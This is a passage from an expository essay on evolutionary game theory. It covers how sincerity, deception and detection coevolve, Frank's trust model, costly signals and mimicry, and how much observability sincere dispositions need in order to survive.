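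The two types earn different amounts at that point. An opportunist's payoff rises from 2 to 5 when scrutiny stops, while a sincere type earns 3 either way. The population therefore fluctuates around 0.75, and opportunists earn as much on average as sincere types if scrutiny lapses about a third of the time.

The model thus predicts a lasting mixture of sincere types and opportunists. In an honest population, nobody has a reason to check anyone, so the first opportunist to appear can exploit everyone he meets. Opportunists can't take over either, because even a few sincere types can find each other through scrutiny, for a net payoff of 3 when everyone else earns 2. Frank's sincere types can spread from very small numbers because they choose their partners freely and can scrutinize them reliably. Gauthier's constrained maximizers met their partners at random, so they could not spread this way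 if there was any chance of exploitation.

The equilibrium share of sincere types depends on how much scrutiny reduces a player's payoff. If it reduces the payoff by c, the share is 1 − c/4, so a reduction of 0.5 gives 87.5 percent sincere types. If the reduction is 2 or more, a sincere type who scrutinises partners does no better than an opportunist, and sincere types cannot spread.

### Signs that are only partly reliable

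Scrutiny always reveals type correctly in the simple example, but in the article's model a sign indicates type only with some probability. In a Japanese-language review, *Can Moral Sentiments Overcome the Limits of Economic Preferences?*, Uno (2021) reconstructed the model and worked out a numerical case. His payoffs run from 1 to 4, which is the same game on another scale, so the figures below use Frank's 6, 4, 2 and 0.

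Each person displays a sign S, which we can think of as how honest they look. It averages 3 among sincere types and 2 among opportunists, and varies by up to 2 in either direction. Anyone with a sign above 4 must be sincere, and anyone below 1 must be an opportunist. Between 1 and 4 the sign only changes the odds. If f(S) is how common a given sign is among sincere types, and g(S) how common it is among opportunists, the probability that someone displaying it is sincere is

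P = hf(S) / (hf(S) + (1 − h)g(S)).

A sincere person who trusts this partner expects 4P, where P is the probability that the partner is sincere. A limited deal that requires no trust would give her 2, so she should trust only if P is at least one half. If 30 percent of the population is sincere, a sign of 3 gives a P of 0.44, which is too low. If 70 percent is sincere, the same sign gives 0.81. She can therefore trust partners with weaker signs when sincere people are more common.

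Everyone wants a partner with a high sign, so the two people with the highest signs pair up, then the next two, and so on. An honest appearance therefore benefits anyone who has it, including an opportunist. No one trusts sincere people who look dishonest, so they get the same payoff of 2 as an opportunist whom everyone recognises.

When sincere types are very rare, they can trust only partners with signs above 4. About 14 percent of them have such signs and earn 4 by pairing with each other, while the others earn 2. Sincere types average 2.28 and opportunists 2, so sincere types spread. When opportunists are very rare, sincere types trust everyone with a sign above 1 and earn 4. About 14 percent of opportunists have signs below 1 and earn 2, but the rest earn 6, so opportunists average 5.43 and spread. The two types earn the same at some mix between these extremes.

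Uno also adds a cost for reading signs, equal to 0.5 on Frank's scale. As in the simple example, nobody reads them once sincere types exceed 87.5 percent. But the population settles at roughly 60 percent sincere types rather than 87.5, because some opportunists look honest enough to pass scrutiny and still earn more than sincere types do.

Whether a higher cost of scrutiny reduces honesty depends on how reliable the scrutiny is. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a Living Economics teaching page on Frank's model, says that a society has more defectors when detection costs more, which is true of the simple example. Uno finds that when signs are noisy, a moderate cost leaves more sincere types than free scrutiny does. People who have to pay for scrutiny do so only when they expect a better partner, and this higher standard excludes more opportunists than sincere types.

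The success of the first few sincere types depends heavily on the 14 percent whom no opportunist can imitate. Suppose instead that even the best sign were only nine times as common among sincere types as among opportunists. If fewer than one person in ten were sincere, someone displaying that sign would more likely be an opportunist. Nobody would trust anybody, and sincere newcomers would gain nothing from their honesty. A lasting mixture could exist only if sincere types had already become common in some other way.

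### Does guilt need an audience?

Guilt could also benefit the person who feels it even if no one else can see it. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, describes Frank's explanation of why evolution would use emotions rather than better calculation. People give too much weight to the present, so the immediate gain from cheating tempts them even when the later damage to their reputation will outweigh it. Guilt is also felt immediately, so it can offset the temptation, and a person who feels it would build a better reputation.

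Collins doubts that emotions are hard to fake, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Cheats may stay rare because people eventually catch them, but then reputation matters more than signs of emotion do. Honest behaviour towards strangers fits both explanations, because people might feel guilt with strangers even if it evolved to protect their reputations. Testing whether strangers can tell in advance who will cheat them would separate the two.

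Frank concedes that some people lie successfully. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who kept his word. Frank answers that a sign nobody could trust would have fallen out of use. He compares liars to the viceroy, a butterfly whose wings resemble those of the foul-tasting monarch. If other butterflies could copy the monarch's markings perfectly and without any disadvantage, the copies would become so common that birds would stop avoiding the pattern. He infers that where originals and copies have long coexisted, perfect copying must be slow or carry a disadvantage. The example is less clear than Frank thought, because David Ritland and Lincoln Brower reported in 1991 that birds find viceroys distasteful too.

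Even if the inference holds for butterflies, the model assumes the equivalent for people by fixing the opportunists' average sign at 2 in every generation. But an opportunist who looks more honest than the others finds more people to exploit, so if looks are inherited, selection should raise that average. Economists later built models in which the signs evolve.

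## Imitation of sincerity, 1990 to 2019

Once cheats can inherit the signs of sincerity, a new sign may soon stop distinguishing sincere individuals from cheats. How soon depends on the effort or resources needed to produce it. A sign that needs none can help cooperation begin, but can't protect it from cheats afterwards.

### The secret handshake

The economist Arthur Robson, in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990), studied populations stuck with an inferior method. Suppose two partners earn 4 each if both use a new method, 2 each if both use the old one, and nothing if their methods differ. A population that uses the old method is evolutionarily stable, because a newcomer who tries the new method alone earns nothing. Robson imagined mutants that recognise each other by a signal, which he called a secret handshake. Giving the signal does not reduce their earnings. They use the new method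 with each other and earn 4, and use the old method with everyone else and earn 2, so they spread until the whole population earns 4.

Nobody gains by faking this handshake, since someone who gives the signal and then uses the old method earns nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutants who cooperate only with other signallers can also spread among defectors, but a mimic can then gain by giving the signal and defecting. Once everyone signals, the signal no longer distinguishes cooperators from mimics, and with Frank's payoffs a mimic always averages 2 more than a cooperator. Mimics therefore replace the cooperators, and everyone earns 2 again.

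Another mutant with a different signal could start the process again, so cooperation may come and go in waves. The economists Thomas Wiseman and Okan Yilankaya analysed these cycles in 2001. But each wave needs a new signal, and a mutant can't stand out if the population already uses every signal its members can produce.

Biologists call a closely related difficulty the green-beard problem. In 1964 William Hamilton described a gene that would give its carriers a visible mark and make them notice and help others with the mark. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as his example. The gene can spread even among animals that are not close relatives, because the help goes to other carriers. But if one gene produces the beard and another produces the helpfulness, some descendants will inherit only the beard. They receive help without giving any, and so leave more offspring than the helpers.

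A green beard can therefore last only if something keeps the mark and the behaviour together. In 1998, Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported a likely case in red fire ants, where workers with a certain gene variant kill queens that lack it. The variant belongs to a long stretch of chromosome that ants inherit as a block, so they rarely inherit the recognition and the behaviour separately. Nobody has found a comparable link between looking honest and having a conscience.

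### What could keep a sign honest

Trustors have reason to be wary of trustees in general, since some are opportunists. Yet a trustor and a sincere trustee both gain if the trustor can tell that the trustee is sincere. The anthropologist Lee Cronk argues in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena* (2005) that hard-to-fake signals are favoured in this situation, where broad groups have conflicting interests but particular members want the same thing.

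A sign can be hard to fake if it burdens cheats more than honest signallers. In the 1970s, the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that animal signals are honest because they are wasteful, an idea known as the handicap principle. A peacock uses a great deal of energy to grow and carry his tail, and a male of high genetic quality can more easily spare the energy for a large one.

A sign of sincerity that costs both types the same would not give a sincere trustee an advantage over an opportunist. Being trusted is worth 2 euros to the sincere trustee and 6 to the opportunist. If the sign costs each of them 1 euro, they end with 1 and 5, and the opportunist is still 4 ahead. If it costs each of them 3, the sincere trustee does better without it, while the opportunist still gains 3 by buying it. The sign gives sincere trustees the advantage only if it costs opportunists at least 4 euros more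 than it costs sincere trustees.

The sincere trustee may lose nothing by signalling. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that an honest signal need not be costly at equilibrium, even when signaller and receiver have conflicting interests. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal therefore signals its true quality, and none incurs the penalty that deters bluffing. Lachmann and colleagues proved that less drastic penalties also work, as long as they rise steeply enough just above the honest level.

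Some honest signals in nature are still risky to send. When baby birds beg for food, the noise may attract predators whether or not the birds are hungry, and Lachmann and colleagues accept that honest begging will then be risky. A risk that is the same for every chick can keep begging honest, because a hungry chick gains more from food than a full one does. This doesn't carry over to the trust game, where the cheat gains more than the honest player.

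The biologist Alan Grafen formalised Zahavi's idea in 1990, and many biologists took his model as proof of it. Penn and Számadó reply in *The Handicap Principle* (2020) that his equations concern marginal costs, the extra cost of a slightly stronger signal, and do not predict the total cost to honest animals. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023), Számadó, Zachar and colleagues describe the condition for honesty as a trade-off between what each individual gains by signalling and what it gives up. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) reached the same conclusion from a laboratory experiment in which people played a signalling game.

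These trade-offs can change during a life. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, notes in *Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive* that some animals increase their sexual displays when they are close to death. They have little future to protect, so exaggeration becomes worthwhile. A trustee on his last deal is in a similar position if the harm from faking falls on his later dealings.

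### Signs that come with the emotion

Frank relied on signs that the emotion itself produces, such as a blush. An opportunist cannot fake such a sign if the face can produce it only with the feeling. But the link between face and feeling also evolved, as Robson and Larry Samuelson objected in a 2011 passage that Heller and Mohlin (2019) quote in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*. Economists had argued that people reveal their preferences by a tightening of the lips or a flash of the eyes. Robson and Samuelson replied that "we cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible", since animals mimic each other and people successfully mislead others about their feelings.

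Selection would favour opportunists with better control of the muscles around their eyes, for instance. Sincere types benefit from a tight link between their feelings and faces, but this doesn't stop the link from loosening in opportunists. An involuntary sign can therefore stay reliable for a long time if mutations that loosen the link are rare. It can stay reliable indefinitely only if loosening the link has some other disadvantage, in which case it is another sign that puts opportunists at a greater disadvantage than sincere types.

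### Penalties for fakers

Other animals can also penalize faking. Male sparrows have black bibs of varying size, and males with "dominant" bibs are more likely to win contests. A large bib takes almost no resources to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their fighting ability. Lachmann and colleagues use this as their example, but note that biologists dispute it.

Sparrows can check a rival's bib by coming closer or, at worst, by starting a fight. A peahen can't check a male's genetic quality when she chooses him, because it shows only later, in the survival and fertility of his offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict that animals with conflicting interests will use cheap signals for what receivers can verify and costly signals for what they can't. They apply this to human language, where a word can have any meaning and take almost no effort to say, yet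 still be reliable if listeners can recognise and punish liars.

Penalties may also last longer than burdens built into the signal. A signaller benefits from any mutation that makes an impressive signal less burdensome, so built-in burdens tend to shrink, but it has no such control over how others treat a bluffer. But penalties fall on whoever seems to be bluffing. If sparrows often misread each other's bibs, they will have harmful fights even when every bib is accurate.

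In a single trust game, the trustor learns that the trustee is an opportunist only after he has kept her money. A penalty for fakers who are caught later can still deter faking, but it has to be large. If fakers are caught one time in four and keep what they took, the penalty must exceed 16 euros to outweigh their 4-euro advantage. Someone must also be willing to impose it, even though doing so often leaves them worse off.

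### Paying to check and paying to fake

A sign can be useful even when cheats can afford to fake it, provided that trustors sometimes check. Suppose every trustee in the trust game displays the sign of sincerity. Some are sincere, and the rest are mimics, opportunists who pay k to fake the sign whenever a trustor is willing to deal with them. A trustor can trust blindly, refuse to deal, or pay c for scrutiny that always reveals whether the trustee is sincere. If she pays for scrutiny, she sends her 3 euros only to a sincere trustee.

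If h is the share of sincere trustees, the trustor's average payoffs are:

- 4h if she trusts blindly
- 3 if she refuses
- 4h + 3(1 − h) − c, or 3 + h − c, if she pays for scrutiny

Scrutiny is better than blind trust when h is below 1 − c/3, and better than refusal when h is above c.

A sincere trustee earns 2 whether or not the trustor checks. If a share x of trustors check and the rest trust blindly, a mimic averages 6(1 − x) − k. The two earn the same when x is (4 − k)/6.

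With a scrutiny cost of 0.25 euros and a faking cost of 1 euro, trustors do best to stop checking when more than about 92 percent of trustees are sincere. Mimics then earn 5 euros while sincere types earn 2, so the sincere share falls. Below that threshold, trustors do best to check. Mimics then lose the euro they spent on faking, and the sincere share rises. At equilibrium, about 92 percent of trustees are sincere and half of the trustors check. Like Frank's mixture of three quarters sincere types, this one always contains some cheats.

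| Cost of scrutiny (c) | Cost of faking (k) | Sincere trustees | Trustors who check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 92% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 92% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 83% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 1 | 77% | 50% |

Making sincerity more expensive to fake doesn't reduce the share of mimics among trustees in this range, because trustors respond by checking less. If nobody checks, mimics do better than sincere types unless faking costs at least 4 euros. Cheaper scrutiny does raise the share of sincere trustees. It also raises trustors' average payoff, from 3.33 euros when scrutiny costs 0.50 to 3.67 when it costs 0.25.

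When scrutiny lowers the trustor's payoff by more than 0.75, it is never the trustor's best option. Trust then collapses because mimics multiply until trustors refuse to deal, as happens whenever trustors cannot tell trustees apart. This assumes that mimics stop faking when nobody will deal with them. If they had to fake all the time, they would lose payoff even without a deal, while sincere types would lose nothing, and a little trust could survive.

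Trust can also fail to start when scrutiny lowers the trustor's payoff only a little. If checking lowers it by 0.25 and fewer than a quarter of trustees are sincere, a trustor does better to refuse than to check, because the check will probably expose a mimic. Unlike in Frank's model, partners here meet at random, so sincere types must already be fairly common for trust to start.

The population may also circle around the balanced mixture without settling there. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, analysed a trust game in which some players inherit a costly but perfect ability to recognise trustworthy partners. With the euro payoffs above, their conditions give the same limits on when scrutiny is worthwhile. The population converged in earlier models, where trustors chose whether to buy information, but Güth and colleagues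 find that it circles when the ability to detect cheats has to evolve. This is plausibly because detectors take generations to become common, and stay common for some time after most of the cheats have gone.

Müller and von Wangenheim (2019), in *Coevolution of Cooperation, Preferences, and Cooperative Signals in Social Dilemmas*, also find lasting cycles in a prisoner's dilemma with signals. Their model population always contains a mix of behaviours, preferences and signals. They suggest that norms of cooperation could rise and fall in this way without any outside shock. If so, we could not infer from a fall in honesty that the environment had changed, or from a period of high honesty that cheats had disappeared for good.

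### When deception and detection evolve together

In the trust game above, checking and faking reduced payoffs by fixed amounts. Heller and Mohlin instead let agents evolve the ability to deceive and to detect deception. Each agent inherits its preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. Every level above the lowest reduces fitness, perhaps because a larger brain uses more energy, or because someone who learns to manipulate people neglects other skills.

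Agents meet at random. If one is more sophisticated, it has some chance of deceiving the other; equally sophisticated agents never deceive each other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then does whatever best serves its own preferences, given that false belief. Without deception, the agents see each other's preferences and settle on a Nash equilibrium, defined by those preferences rather than by fitness.

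Heller and Mohlin found that, in games without tied payoffs, a population can be stable only if everyone's actions produce the largest total payoff. Their proof adapts Robson's handshake. If agents of some type do badly when they meet each other, a mutant can imitate them in all other meetings but cooperate with its own kind. The mutant then earns more than they do and spreads.

Cooperation is not always stable, however. Heller and Mohlin calculate the "effective cost of deception" by dividing the cost of each higher level of sophistication by its chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level, then taking the smallest result. If agents can also punish a partner who won't cooperate, cooperation is stable when the gain from cheating a cooperator is no greater than the effective cost of deception.

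With Frank's payoffs, cheating a cooperator yields 6 rather than 4, a gain of 2. Suppose a more sophisticated mutant gives up 0.5 in payoff for its ability to deceive, and deceives a fifth of the cooperators it meets. Its average gain is 0.4, less than the 0.5 it gives up, so it fails. If it could deceive half of them, its average gain would be 1 and it would spread.

In the stable population everyone cooperates at the lowest level of sophistication, so nobody invests in deception or detection. As with the free signals in Lachmann's example, agents stay honest because of a disadvantage that none of them incurs. But they defect against partners whose preferences would lead them to cheat, much as Gauthier's constrained maximizers do.

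If deception takes too little effort, no population playing the prisoner's dilemma is stable. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would then cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods when agents of different sophistication coexist and cooperate less.

Sophistication can also leave everyone worse off. In rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Heller and Mohlin describe a stable population in which sophisticated agents always beat naive ones, but having the ability lowers their payoff by 1. If nine in ten agents are sophisticated, they win only one game in ten by deception, so they average 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The naive agents lose nine games in ten to them and also average −0.9. Everyone would average 0 if nobody had the ability.

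In Heller and Mohlin's model, an opportunist of ordinary intelligence who happens to have an honest face cannot deceive someone equally intelligent. They say their results still hold if such a cheat succeeds with a sufficiently small probability, but Frank's problem was that an honest face might succeed often. They also treat deceiving others and seeing through them as a single ability, although they accept that the two are probably not identical in reality.

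Cooperation also depends on agents seeing each other's preferences perfectly whenever deception fails. In an extension of the model, an agent who isn't being deceived sees its partner's preferences only with probability p. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, no population is stable if p is even slightly below 1, however large the fitness penalty for deception. But Heller and Mohlin's standard of stability is demanding, because a population must resist every possible group of mutants, whichever equilibrium follows their arrival. They suggest using a weaker standard for such cases, or studying how the population changes over time.

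## How much must be visible?, 1992 to 2013

In the 1990s economists began to work out how often partners must be able to read a disposition for it to survive. Most used indirect evolution models, in which agents act on their preferences and selection favours the preferences that bring higher material payoffs. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered the method in 1992. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) traces the idea to earlier papers by Becker, Hirshleifer, Frank and others.

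In such a model each agent inherits a preference, such as a dislike of betrayal that he would give up 5 euros to avoid. Two agents meet, and each does what he most wants, given what he knows about the other. Selection then compares agents only by the euros they end up with, so a trustee's guilt affects his success only by changing what he returns. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, note that we can think of preferences as changing more slowly than actions, so that people have adjusted to each other before the mix of preferences shifts.

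In the ultimatum game, the demands that selection favours depend on what proposers can see. Suppose each responder inherits a minimum acceptable offer. If proposers can see this minimum, they match it, and selection favours ever higher demands, as Akdeniz and van Veelen point out. If they can't, a demanding responder gets the same offers as everyone else and loses money whenever he refuses one, so selection favours lower demands.

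### When nobody can see

Two papers from 2001 generalised the second half of that example. Ely and Yilankaya, in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, showed that when agents meet at random and selection rewards only what they do, the population's behaviour must settle on a Nash equilibrium of the material game. This equilibrium is defined by material payoffs, not by what the agents want. Ok and Vega-Redondo, in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found that selfish preferences can resist small numbers of newcomers in essentially any standard setting if nobody can observe preferences and the population forms many separate groups.

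A hidden preference can change only its owner's behaviour, because partners respond to what people in the population do on average, and one newcomer hardly affects that average. If his preference leads him away from the act that pays best, he loses money and nobody treats him better in return.

The Nash result restricts people's behaviour but not their motives. If no trustor ever sends money, a trustee with a strong conscience earns as much as an opportunist, so selection doesn't remove his conscience. An even split in the ultimatum game is a Nash outcome if responders would refuse anything less. But responders who would accept 1 euro earn as much, so selection doesn't preserve the willingness to refuse. If some proposers offer 1 euro by mistake, responders who refuse earn less than those who accept.

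### When everyone can see

Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example of two people who fish in the same lake. If one fishes with effort x and the other with effort y, the first earns

(10 − y/2)x − x².

When two people fish, the more one fishes, the less the other earns per unit of effort. If both care only about their own earnings, each chooses an effort of 4 and earns 16. Suppose a spiteful newcomer replaces one of them and subtracts half of the other person's earnings from his own when he decides how much to fish. If the other person can see this, she expects him to fish heavily and cuts her effort to 3.87. He chooses 4.52 and earns 16.02, while she earns 14.98. A few spiteful people can therefore invade, because they earn slightly more than the 16 that self-interested people each earn when paired.

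If she could not see his spite, she would keep her effort at 4. He would then choose 4.5 and earn 15.75, so spite would die out. Even when spite is visible, two spiteful people earn only 14.81 each when they meet, so if these are the only two types, spite stops spreading at about 13 percent of the population.

*What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002; journal version 2007) showed that such cases are normal in games where players choose from a continuous range, like the effort in the lake. In almost every such game, some degree of almost any distortion of a player's aims earns the player more if others can see it.

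In the lake example, suppose a visible disposition makes someone fish with effort 4.1 instead of 4. Since 4 was already his best choice, the change by itself lowers his payoff by only 0.01. But the other person responds by fishing less, which raises the first person's payoff by about 0.05. Doubling the distortion, to an effort of 4.2, quadruples the loss to 0.04 but only doubles the gain. A small enough distortion in the right direction therefore raises his payoff overall, so a population cannot settle on pure concern for material payoffs.

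Selection for visible dispositions can leave the whole population worse or better off. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, players can overrate the return on their effort. With the lake's numbers, everyone ends up overrating the basic return of 10 by about 0.53, fishes too hard and earns about 15.5 rather than 16. If each person's effort instead raised the other's return, as in a joint project, everyone would end up overrating the basic return by 0.91, and their earnings would rise from 44.4 to 46.3.

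The proof depends on small distortions having small effects. Heifetz and colleagues warn that it doesn't apply when players choose between a few fixed options. A trustee acts differently only if his guilt outweighs the full 4 euros he could gain by betrayal, so honesty can't start as a slight tendency that costs him little money and gradually grow stronger.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, object that indirect evolution artificially restricts what agents can do by assuming that they always play a Nash equilibrium given their preferences. The lake example depends on this assumption, because spite is profitable there only if the other person responds by reducing her effort. If she kept her effort at 4 whoever she met, the spiteful newcomer would get 15.75 and would gain nothing from having his spite seen.

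### Between full sight and none

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) covers these cases in a single model, in which agents meet at random and observe each other's preferences always, never or with some probability. When agents always observe preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning here that it gives the highest material payoff the two players can get by using the same strategy. When they never do, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium.

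In the prisoner's dilemma the two requirements conflict, because the only Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, is less efficient than mutual cooperation. Dekel and colleagues found that, among outcomes without randomisation, a stable outcome must still be efficient when players almost always observe each other's preferences, and must still be a Nash equilibrium when they almost never do. They also found that even a very small chance of observation can destabilise an inefficient Nash equilibrium.

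With Frank's payoffs, for example, everyone in a population of defectors earns 2. Suppose a few newcomers cooperate when they recognise their own kind and defect otherwise. If each of them recognises the other with probability p, independently, two newcomers who meet average

4p² + 6p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + 2p.

This is above 2 for any positive p, so even a little visibility lets the newcomers spread in a population of cheaters. But mutual cooperation can't be the stable outcome when p is very small, because someone who defects against cooperators usually escapes notice.

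The result is different for the lake. Heifetz and colleagues let players see each other's preferences in only some of their meetings. With the lake's numbers, players overrate the return on effort by 0.53 if they always see each other's preferences, by 0.26 if they see them half the time, and by 0.05 if they see them one time in ten. The disposition shrinks roughly in proportion to how often they see them, and disappears only if they never do. Heifetz and colleagues also find that dispositions survive when readings contain errors, but this result requires a limit on the size of the errors, so that some readings still distinguish players with a disposition from those without one.

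### The threshold in the trust game

In the trust game, observability determines both whether sincerity survives and whether it takes over. Suppose a trustor learns the trustee's disposition with probability p, at no cost and without error. When she learns it, she sends her 3 euros to a sincere trustee but keeps them if the trustee is an opportunist. With probability 1 − p, she knows only h, the share of trustees who are sincere.

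As before, an uninformed trustor sends the money only if h is at least 3/4, since her average return of 4h euros must cover the 3 euros she gives up.

Let t be the probability that an uninformed trustor sends the money. A sincere trustee earns 2 whenever he receives it, so he averages

2p + 2(1 − p)t.

An opportunist receives it only from uninformed trustors, and then keeps 6, so he averages

6(1 − p)t.

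The sincere trustee's advantage is the difference between them:

2p − 4(1 − p)t.

If p is 0, this is −4t. Sincerity is never an advantage, and the two types are level only when nobody sends money.

Now suppose p is between 0 and 2/3. If fewer than three quarters of trustees are sincere, uninformed trustors keep their money and t is 0. Sincere trustees average 2p and opportunists nothing, so the sincere share rises. If more than three quarters are sincere, uninformed trustors all send their money and t is 1. Sincere trustees then earn 2 and opportunists 6(1 − p), which is more than 2 for any p below 2/3, so the sincere share falls. It settles at 75 percent, where an uninformed trustor does equally well by sending or keeping the money. For both types of trustee to earn the same at that point, t must satisfy 2p = 4(1 − p)t, which gives

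t = p/(2(1 − p)).

At p = 2/3, this formula gives t = 1. Above 2/3, sincere trustees earn more than opportunists even when every uninformed trustor sends money, so sincere trustees take over the population.

| Observability (p) | Sincere trustees | Uninformed trustors who send money | Average payoff of a trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 6% | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 21% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 1.50 |
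| 0.6 | 75% | 75% | 1.80 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |

Better observability doesn't reduce the share of opportunists until p reaches 2/3. Below that point, uninformed trustors send money more often as observability improves, which makes up for what opportunists lose to better-informed trustors. The share of honest people in a population would therefore be a poor measure of how well its members can read each other, and a better one would be how often they trust strangers.

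Sincere newcomers can enter a population of opportunists at any positive p. Gauthier's constrained maximizers had to be common already if they ran any risk of exploitation, but a sincere trustee runs no such risk because he moves last. Akdeniz and van Veelen make a similar point about the ultimatum game, where partners don't have to recognise commitment every time as long as it sometimes brings a better offer.

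But the first sincere trustees have only a small advantage when p is small, and mistakes can erase it. At p = 0.01, opportunists earn more than sincere trustees if uninformed trustors send money by mistake more than about once in 200 times. At p = 0.3, opportunists earn more only if trustors make this mistake more than a fifth of the time.

The threshold of 2/3 also depends on the payoffs. Sincerity takes over when p exceeds 1 − R/T, where R is what a trustee earns by honouring trust and T is what he earns by betraying it. If betrayal earned 20 euros instead of 6, the threshold would rise to 0.9. A more generous promise lowers the share of sincere trustees at which uninformed trustors start sending money, but it raises the threshold for p. If sincere trustees returned 5 euros and kept 1, the share would be 60 percent and the threshold 5/6.

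One further assumption matters as much as p does: the trustee can't tell whether the trustor has read him. Suppose a trustee returns the 4 euros only to trustors who know his disposition. A trustor who reads him correctly still does well to send the money, since he will return it to her. He earns 2 from her and 6 from an uninformed trustor who trusts him. In a population of sincere trustees he therefore averages 2p + 6(1 − p), which is more than 2 whenever p is below 1. No threshold short of perfect observability protects sincerity from such a trustee. (Whether anything similar applies to AI systems is one of the questions about their training.)

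### Small groups

Ok and Vega-Redondo's result requires many groups and can fail when there are only a few people. Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler showed in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations* (1999) that a taste for refusing unfair offers can survive in small groups even when nobody can see who has it.

A group of three shows how this can happen. Each person proposes a split of 4 euros to each of the other two. If everyone would accept 1 euro, every proposer offers 1. Each person then earns 3 euros from each of two proposals and 1 from each of two responses, for a total of 8.

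Now suppose one of the three would refuse anything below 2. The others know the group contains a refuser, but not who it is. They expect one of their two partners to refuse an offer of 1, so offering 1 would earn them 1.5 on average, and they offer 2 instead. The refuser knows that neither of her partners would refuse 1, so she offers 1 and keeps 3. She earns 6 as a proposer and 4 as a responder, a total of 10. The others earn 7 each.

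In a group of ten with a single refuser, the others still offer 1 because they know that only one of their nine partners would refuse. The refuser turns down nine offers and loses 9 euros, while each of the others loses 3. People in small groups therefore don't need to read each other, but they do need to know what kinds of people the group contains, and one person must be able to change how the rest behave.

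This doesn't work for sincerity. In the trust game, with the same knowledge, an opportunist in any group of four or more earns at least as much as a sincere member. A refuser benefits because she faces one refuser fewer than the others do, but a sincere person is at a disadvantage because he faces one sincere partner fewer. He also gives money to his rivals whenever they trust him. Small group size can therefore help to explain anger at unfair offers, but not promise-keeping.

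### Like with like

Alger and Weibull keep preferences hidden but drop the assumption that people meet at random. Their index of assortativity, σ, is the probability that a rare newcomer's partner is another newcomer of the same type. It is 0 under random matching, 1/2 between siblings, and 1 if people meet only their own kind. People who live near where they were born may also meet others like themselves without recognising the similarity.

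Alger and Weibull found that selection then favours a preference they call *Homo moralis*. Someone with this preference partly wants to maximise her own payoff, and partly wants to do whatever would be best if everyone did the same. If π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y, she maximises

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

Her degree of morality, κ, is the weight she puts on what would happen if her partner acted as she does. At κ = 0 she is selfish, and at κ = 1 she considers only what would happen if everyone acted alike. Alger and Weibull show that the stable degree of morality equals σ. It is therefore 0 under random matching, which agrees with the 2001 results.

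To see why, consider a rare newcomer who plays z in a population that plays x. With probability σ he meets another newcomer, and otherwise he meets a resident, so he averages

(1 − σ)π(z, x) + σπ(z, z).

A resident with κ = σ already maximises exactly this when she chooses her behaviour. A rare newcomer can at best match the residents' payoff, because the residents already behave in the way that would benefit him most.

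With Frank's payoffs, everyone in a population of cooperators earns 4. A rare defector earns 6 from residents and 2 from other defectors, or 6 − 4σ on average. Cooperation therefore resists defectors when σ is above 1/2, and for siblings it is exactly 1/2. Nobody has to identify who will cooperate, because cooperators benefit from meeting each other more often than they would by chance.

In the trust game, suppose everyone is equally likely to be trustor or trustee, and a euro is worth the same in either role. If all trustors send their money and all trustees return 4 euros, each person averages 3 euros. A newcomer who sends money as a trustor but keeps everything as a trustee averages 5 euros with residents and 3 with his own kind, so his overall average is 5 − 2σ. This is more than 3 unless σ is exactly 1, so he can invade. The total stays at 6 euros whatever the trustee returns, so someone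 who asks what would be best if everyone acted alike has no reason to prefer returning the money to keeping it.

Sending the money raises the total from 3 euros to 6. If σ is above 1/2, the stable behaviour is to send the money and keep whatever one receives. This is generosity towards one's own kind rather than promise-keeping. If money were worth more to whoever had less, returning some of it could also evolve, but as a form of sharing. Like-with-like matching can explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without observability, but it doesn't explain why a trustee would keep his word.

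It also requires relatives to compete less with each other than they cooperate. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe a cancellation effect, which arises when those who help each other also compete with each other. If someone helps a neighbour who shares her genes, the neighbour's extra offspring may take the place of other neighbours who also carry those genes. If competition is as local as help, the effect completely cancels the advantage of helping.

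Small groups also make it harder for like to meet like. A single newcomer can't meet anyone of her own type, but each of the others can meet her, so she is less likely than they are to meet someone of her type. Alger and Weibull note that this can make assortativity negative in finite populations. The small groups that help those who refuse unfair offers therefore hinder the first cooperators.

Alger and Weibull also take the matching as given, so people in their model cannot choose partners or imitate the type that others prefer. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* argues that indirect evolution is incomplete unless it accounts for how preferences affect who meets whom. But if people seek out their own kind, they must be able to recognise them, which gives cheats a reason to resemble them.

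## Anger between two parties, 1999 to 2021

Taking revenge harms the avenger, so a taste for revenge can benefit its holder only by deterring other people from offending. That taste can gradually erode, because someone slightly less vengeful than her neighbours suffers a little less harm whenever deterrence fails, and still deters offences just as well if nobody notices the difference.

### How much vengefulness survives?

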